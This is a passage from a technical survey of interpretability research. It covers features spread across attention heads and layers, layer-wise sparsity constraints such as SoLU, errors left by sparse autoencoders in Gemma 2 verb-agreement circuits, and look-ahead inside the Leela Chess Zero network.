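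If they are right, this attentional feature is high-rank, meaning it reads and writes many independent directions. Attention-output SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa would all break it up, because each of their features writes only one direction. The same happens to induction. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that came mainly from one induction head. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for predicting one particular token by induction, as the "board" feature does. An analyst could describe this as 450 features or as one head that copies whatever token followed the current one last time.

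The finding that half of the Lorsa heads draw on several original heads doesn't mean that half of the layer's behaviours do. If two original heads together implemented a single copying behaviour and Lorsa split it into hundreds of narrow heads, each narrow head would count separately as spread over both original heads.

When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", one Lorsa head responds when the first number is from 27 to 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. One could describe this as a single feature for 36 spread over three heads, or as three features with one head each.

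Searching for natural groups of features has not settled what the right unit is. Jermyn and colleagues clustered features with similar head loadings and found that cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range. They had expected many small clusters for narrow rules such as skip-trigrams, and a few large ones for copying behaviours. They concluded that attention behaviours may form a continuum, from ones that move a single direction to ones that move a large part of the residual stream.

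The rules for where to attend may also need many dimensions. Lorsa's reconstruction became much worse when its QK circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads' circuits. Anthropic's team couldn't reproduce real attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of one-dimensional query and key features. Luger and colleagues think most attentional features might need only two to six dimensions, which would be manageable. But they think some might need nearly as many as a whole head has.

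### The search for a confirmed case

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attentional features are spread across heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that determine where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line don't qualify because, although they do something complex as a group, each makes sense by itself.

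Another good example would be a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have some other clear role when strongly active. Bricken and colleagues found a Hebrew text feature hidden this way among neurons.

By these criteria, the "you" feature in Pythia-160M is a poor candidate because both heads behind it are recognisable induction heads. The "Which" feature might be better, but Kissane and colleagues described only what its heads do together.

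A year earlier, Jermyn and colleagues had written that they were "more confident" of attention superposition across both heads and layers. Adam Jermyn is an author of both papers, and the two statements are compatible. The earlier statement was based on averages over many thousands of features, which can raise confidence that sharing exists without showing how any particular feature works. In the later paper, Jermyn and his coauthors also suspect that sharing exists, but they want one example that researchers fully understand.

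*HeadVis* weakens part of the earlier argument, however. Jermyn and colleagues gave extra weight to their single-head test because multitoken transcoders combine attention patterns in the same way as Anthropic's toy model, which fits five attentional features into two heads. Luger and colleagues now say it isn't clear that any of the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads. Something must still explain why the restricted transcoder needed extra features, but there is less reason to assume that the toy model's explanation is the right one.

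The closest thing to a confirmed case appeared the day after *HeadVis*. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their weight decomposition of a small language model handles attention computations satisfactorily even when they involve several heads, perhaps for the first time. *Paper Summary*, published by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, gives two examples. In one, the model attends to the previous token, and in the other it moves information at syntactic boundaries. In each example, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights "seem to interact", and both pieces are spread over several heads.

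One piece of a layer's query matrix can contribute to the queries of several heads, but each head still computes its own attention pattern. If two heads each implemented the complete previous-token rule, one pair of pieces could describe both, and the penalty on the number of important pieces would favour this over a separate pair for each head. A shared pair therefore shows that several heads use the same condition, but each head may be able to apply it without the others.

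The previous-token behaviour probably fails the *HeadVis* test, since an analyst can describe separately what each of its heads carries from that token. The syntactic behaviour is a stronger candidate. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the heads' individual patterns make little sense and that the behaviour appears only when the heads are combined. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have shown this for any behaviour of a real language model.

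## Can constraints on one layer at a time expose computation spread across depth?

If researchers can't untangle a trained model, they can try training one that is easier to interpret, for example by penalising each MLP when many of its neurons are active at once. This constraint is layer-wise, meaning it applies to each layer separately. Even if every layer satisfies it, the model can still use a code that is spread across layers and can't be read from any single one.

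### A code that is sparse in every layer

Suppose a network has to recognise four kinds of text. It has two layers with two neurons each, and exactly one neuron per layer is active on any text.

| Text | Active neuron in layer 1 | Active neuron in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French prose | A1 | B1 |
| Computer code | A1 | B2 |
| Recipes | A2 | B1 |
| Contracts | A2 | B2 |

Each active neuron adds 5 to the logits of the two classes it serves. When the input is French prose, the logits total 10 for French prose, 5 each for code and recipes, and 0 for contracts, so the right class has a probability of 98.7%. If an analyst silences either layer, the right class ties with one other class, each at just under 50%.

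Each layer has only one active neuron, the fewest it can have without being entirely inactive, yet every neuron responds to two unrelated classes. An SAE trained on either layer would reconstruct its activations perfectly with two features, one active at a time. The layer 1 features would separate French prose and code from everything else, and the layer 2 features would separate French prose and recipes from everything else, but no feature in either layer would represent French prose alone.

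A sparsity penalty summed over the layers can't detect the problem. If the classes were French questions, French statements, English questions and English statements, A1 would mean "French", B1 would mean "question", and every neuron would have one clear meaning. The activations would still be identical, with two neurons active on every text, so the penalty would be the same.

A dictionary trained on both layers together can give each pair of neurons its own entry. For example, ReLU(A1 + B1 − 1) is 1 only when neurons A1 and B1 are both active, so each text activates one entry instead of two neurons. The dictionary could also merge "French" and "question" into one entry, which would be less helpful. An analyst still has to check which texts activate each entry.

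With only four classes, training could avoid the shared code by giving each class its own neuron in one layer and leaving the other layer inactive, which would lower the penalty. This is impossible when there are more classes than neurons. Two layers of 100 neurons can distinguish 10,000 classes if each class uses a different pair of neurons, one from each layer. If each active neuron adds 10 instead of 5, the right class still gets 99.1% of the probability.

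### Neurons that need the residual stream

Brian Chen and Chris Olah of Anthropic described a related case in January 2024. They trained a one-layer transformer with a penalty that kept most of its neurons inactive. One neuron responded mainly to "'s" after "it", a slash after "and", and "of" after "many" or "some". No other neuron was active to show which of the three had occurred, but the model still made sensible predictions for each.

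The missing information was in the residual stream, which carries the current token directly to the output. Presumably the slash in the stream raises the scores of tokens that often follow a slash, the neuron raises the scores of tokens that suit any of its three contexts, and only a token raised by both gets a high total. The stream then corresponds to layer 1 in the illustration and the neuron to layer 2.

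Chen and Olah suggest this may be cross-layer superposition. It fits the definition only loosely, because the stream carries the token but doesn't compute part of a feature. The model has a single MLP, so it also can't be an example of two MLPs sharing a computation. The same notes list a toy language model with cross-layer superposition as an open problem.

The penalty made the model harder to analyse in one respect. A dictionary trained on one layer may separate features shared among that layer's neurons, but if a neuron shares features with the residual stream, the analyst has to decompose the stream too. The stream has no natural axes, because rotating it and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no obvious set of coordinates that training could make sparse. Chen and Olah therefore consider it counterproductive to trade the first kind of sharing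 for the second.

To rule it out, they trained a second model in which the MLP's output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. This second model made much worse predictions and still had polysemantic neurons, even when only one neuron was active at a time. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy". After a weak activation the model predicted words such as "was" and "said", and after a strong one it predicted "acy".

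A single neuron can do this because the logits of different tokens can rise at different rates. In an example that Chen and Olah give, a neuron's strength x is 1, 2 or 3 for three features that never occur together, and the output layer computes three logits from it:

| Strength x | Logit of A: x | Logit of B: 3x − 3 | Logit of C: 5x − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feature A) | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 (feature B) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
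| 3 (feature C) | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The right answer's logit is the highest by 1 in every row, so multiplying the logits by 100 gives the right answer a probability close to 1. An SAE would have trouble with this code because all three features lie along the same direction and differ only in strength. Chen and Olah think the code would be even harder to work with than ordinary superposition.

Strength can be easier to follow when all its values measure one quantity, unlike those of the pronoun neuron, which stand for unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code. In one model, the strength of a single channel tracks how deeply a list is nested. The model computes this strength as an average over all earlier tokens, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute it. As predicted, long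 nested lists made the model close one bracket where it should have closed two.

### When nothing tells the meanings apart

Bricken and colleagues first expected that training for sparse activations would produce models that were readable but performed worse. After several attempts, they concluded that the approach could not make language models fully monosemantic. In their toy case, which has four features and one on-off neuron, nothing in the model separates the neuron's two meanings.

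The argument depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. Under squared error, a neuron with two meanings may do no better than a neuron with one, and sometimes does worse. SAEs train on squared error, so the argument doesn't apply to them in the same way.

An analyst can use the model's predictions to tell this kind of ambiguity from a hidden code. If a neuron has two meanings and the model splits its prediction between them, the model may lack the information to tell which one applies. If it predicts confidently and correctly in both cases, the missing information must be in another layer, in the residual stream or in how strongly the neuron activates. The four-class network and both of Chen and Olah's examples fall into the second case.

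### Features that return through LayerNorm

In an earlier attempt at Anthropic, researchers built the constraint into the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in every MLP with one that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Strong neurons suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

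Using SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that an extra LayerNorm after the SoLU recovered the lost performance. The resulting models, which ranged from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading texts that strongly activated it, looking for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% without SoLU to about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could be chance. A 16-layer model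 with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two kinds of model.

The LayerNorm can also undo the suppression. Suppose a feature gives four neurons the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU turns these into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which restores (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU's output for this feature is about a sixth as long as its output for (4, 0, 0, 0), but LayerNorm makes the two equally long. An analyst who looks at the neurons before LayerNorm sees very little of the spread-out feature, although the rest of the model receives it at full strength.

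The model would behave identically if it used x · exp(x) in place of SoLU, because the softmax divides every neuron's value by the same number and LayerNorm removes any factor that all the neurons share. The exponential still favours features that activate one neuron strongly, so the architecture may align some features with neurons while others pass through in small activations.

One of the researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples, informally and not blind, and found that after LayerNorm the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features essential to the model's performance remain hidden in this way. They warn that an analyst who studied only the SoLU activations could wrongly believe that those activations covered everything.

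The researchers have also become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because later experiments made them doubt that a neuron's strongest activations are a good guide to its weaker ones. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore doesn't show that superposition decreased by a similar amount.

These hidden features stay within one layer, so they aren't cross-layer superposition, and a dictionary trained on the activations after LayerNorm might find them. But the performance results are relevant to any layer-wise constraint. This constraint substantially reduced performance until the LayerNorm let features get around it. When a constraint barely affects a model's performance, one possible reason is that the model is still doing what the constraint was supposed to prevent.

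### What one-layer dictionaries leave unexplained

Inspecting a trained model one layer at a time can also miss things the model needs. Researchers studied the errors (whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct) of the Gemma Scope SAEs in Gemma 2 2B. They used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must be plural to agree with "girls".

They scored the model's preference for the right verb form on a scale where 1 matched the full model and 0 matched a model in which every feature and error in the circuit had its average value. They replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two of the 26 layers, which reduced the score to 0.13. They then kept those errors at their averages and set some of the SAE features back to their normal values.

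| Features restored | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The main "plural subject" feature at layer 18 | no improvement |
| 25 features at layer 18 | up to 0.6 |
| 25 features at each of layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.9 |
| 3 features at each of layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

The researchers suggest that some of these features are in cross-layer superposition, so the unfinished parts end up in the error of earlier SAEs and a later SAE represents the finished feature. This fits their finding that, when they averaged the errors in only four neighbouring layers at a time, layers 14 to 17 mattered most and groups starting at layer 18 or later mattered very little.

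The repair is weak evidence because it would work under almost any explanation. Restoring a later feature gives the model the result directly, however the model would normally have reached it. For example, a multi-step circuit with an incomplete dictionary could produce the same pattern. Suppose layer 15 computes an ordinary feature, such as "the relative clause has ended", that layer 18 needs but the SAEs miss. Averaging the errors would then break the circuit, and restoring the output of layer 18 would repair it.

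The researchers consider this explanation but find it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss a feature for something as common as verb agreement. They think it slightly more likely that the errors contain cruder versions of the same features, which the model learned earlier in training and still uses. But averaging the errors did more damage than one would expect if they contained only a secondary mechanism.

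Another possibility is that the errors contain logical combinations of simpler features. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to detect such combinations. The probes worked better on the errors than on the SAE's reconstruction, but they worked well on both. In a wider set of tests, probes on the errors at first outperformed probes on the full residual stream, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method.

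The interventions are also hard to interpret. The repair worked better when the errors were set to zero than when they were set to their averages, which the researchers found counterintuitive because zeroing should disturb the model more. They tried to test their hypothesis with a crosscoder, but many of its latents never became active.

Whichever explanation is right, an auditor who read only the SAE features up to layer 17 would miss something the model needs to choose the verb. The auditor would find the "plural subject" features at layers 18 and 19 but not know how the model computed them. Better dictionaries at each layer would solve this if the SAEs merely missed ordinary features, but would help less if each layer held only a fragment that means little by itself.

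### What layer-wise constraints can still do

Layer-wise constraints make some parts of a model easier to interpret, and an analyst needs interpretable parts to start tracing a computation that layers may share. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary language models, but they quickly understood many of that layer's neurons in SoLU models. Three separate neurons fired on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, one for each language, and none fired on the English word.

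Sparse layers also reduce the number of neuron combinations that could carry a code shared across layers. If a 20-layer model has 1,000 active neurons per layer on a single token, there are 190 million pairs of active neurons from different layers. With five active neurons per layer, there are 4,750. An analyst could list the texts on which each pair is active, and in the four-class network this would immediately show that A1 and B1 together mean French prose. Codes that use three or four layers would take longer to find, because there are many more combinations to check.

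But a limit on each layer could also lead a model to spread a computation over more layers. In the four-layer AND network, 64 neurons are active for a pair of inputs, 16 in each layer. If only four neurons per layer could be active, 64 active neurons would require at least 16 layers. None of these experiments shows whether this happens in training, because Chen and Olah's models had only one layer and the SoLU study evaluated neurons one at a time.

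Constraints on the whole network can also limit the connections between layers. Gao and colleagues set all but about 1 in 1,000 weights to zero in their sparsest models, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. In the four-class example, if every class has its own input and output channel, the shared code needs 16 connections, while four neurons with one class each need 8. Weight sparsity therefore favours one class per neuron, regardless of which layers the neurons are in. For simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss. The circuit that chooses the quotation mark to close a string links an MLP in layer 0 to an attention head in layer 10 with nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining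 weights in such models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. Parameter decomposition looks for similarly simple structure in the weights of models that are already trained. However, Gao and colleagues allow every weight matrix the same share of nonzero weights, so a computation that is too large for one layer can still use the next layer's share. They also found that concepts were often still spread over several nodes that had other functions too. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

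### Look-ahead across the layers of a chess network

Layer-by-layer inspection is hardest when a computation takes many layers, as an internal search might. In a search, a system compares possible courses of action before choosing one. The clearest evidence of something similar comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network inside the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the hand-written search that the engine normally combines with it. The network receives one position and computes a probability for each legal move in a single pass through 15 layers.

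The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores for a square at every layer. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes the knight, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

For each puzzle they made a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice of move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed position. The squares that mattered most varied with depth:

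| Layers | Most important square | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | the square that differs between the positions | h6 |
| Middle | the destination of the third move | h4 |
| Late | the destination of the first move | g6 |

At layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares had an average effect of only 0.55. The network was evidently using information about a move that White could make only after Black's reply.

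A head in layer 12 often carries this information back to the move the network has to choose now, by attending from the first move's destination to the third's. Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

They also found 78 heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers, that attend along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the heads help compute what the piece could do after the third move.

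A layer-by-layer audit could find part of this computation. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that identified the third move with 92% accuracy from the activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. But the probe must also be given the destination of the first move, which comes from the network's final output. They based its design on the layer-12 head and trained it on puzzles with known solutions. An auditor who had no reason to suspect look-ahead would probably not have built it.

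The heads would look even less suspicious to the auditor. A head that attends along knight moves is easy to interpret, and it would be useful even to a network that never looks ahead. The auditor would find such heads in layer after layer, each with a clear and ordinary description. To discover that these heads also trace the consequences of a future move, the researchers had to block particular connections and observe the effect on the network's choice.

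Making each layer sparser would not remove this difficulty, because much of the look-ahead seems to be a multi-step circuit in which later layers use what earlier ones have stored. Different layers may also share some of the work, but Jenner and colleagues blocked all the heads for a piece type at once, so their experiment can't show whether heads in several layers each supply part of the analysis or one layer's heads would be enough.

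The evidence for search is also limited. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela does consider several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

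If a network did compare several lines, it could spread the comparison over many layers, with each layer adding a little to the score of the better move. An auditor might then find the candidate moves in the middle layers and the chosen move at the end, but no single layer where the network makes the choice. Adding up what every layer contributes to each candidate's score would reveal the gradual shift, if the auditor could identify the directions that hold those scores.

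Finding look-ahead in the middle layers isn't enough to predict which move the network will play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to see whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead." An auditor who found a winning line at layer 10 would still have to follow the remaining layers to learn whether the network acts on it.
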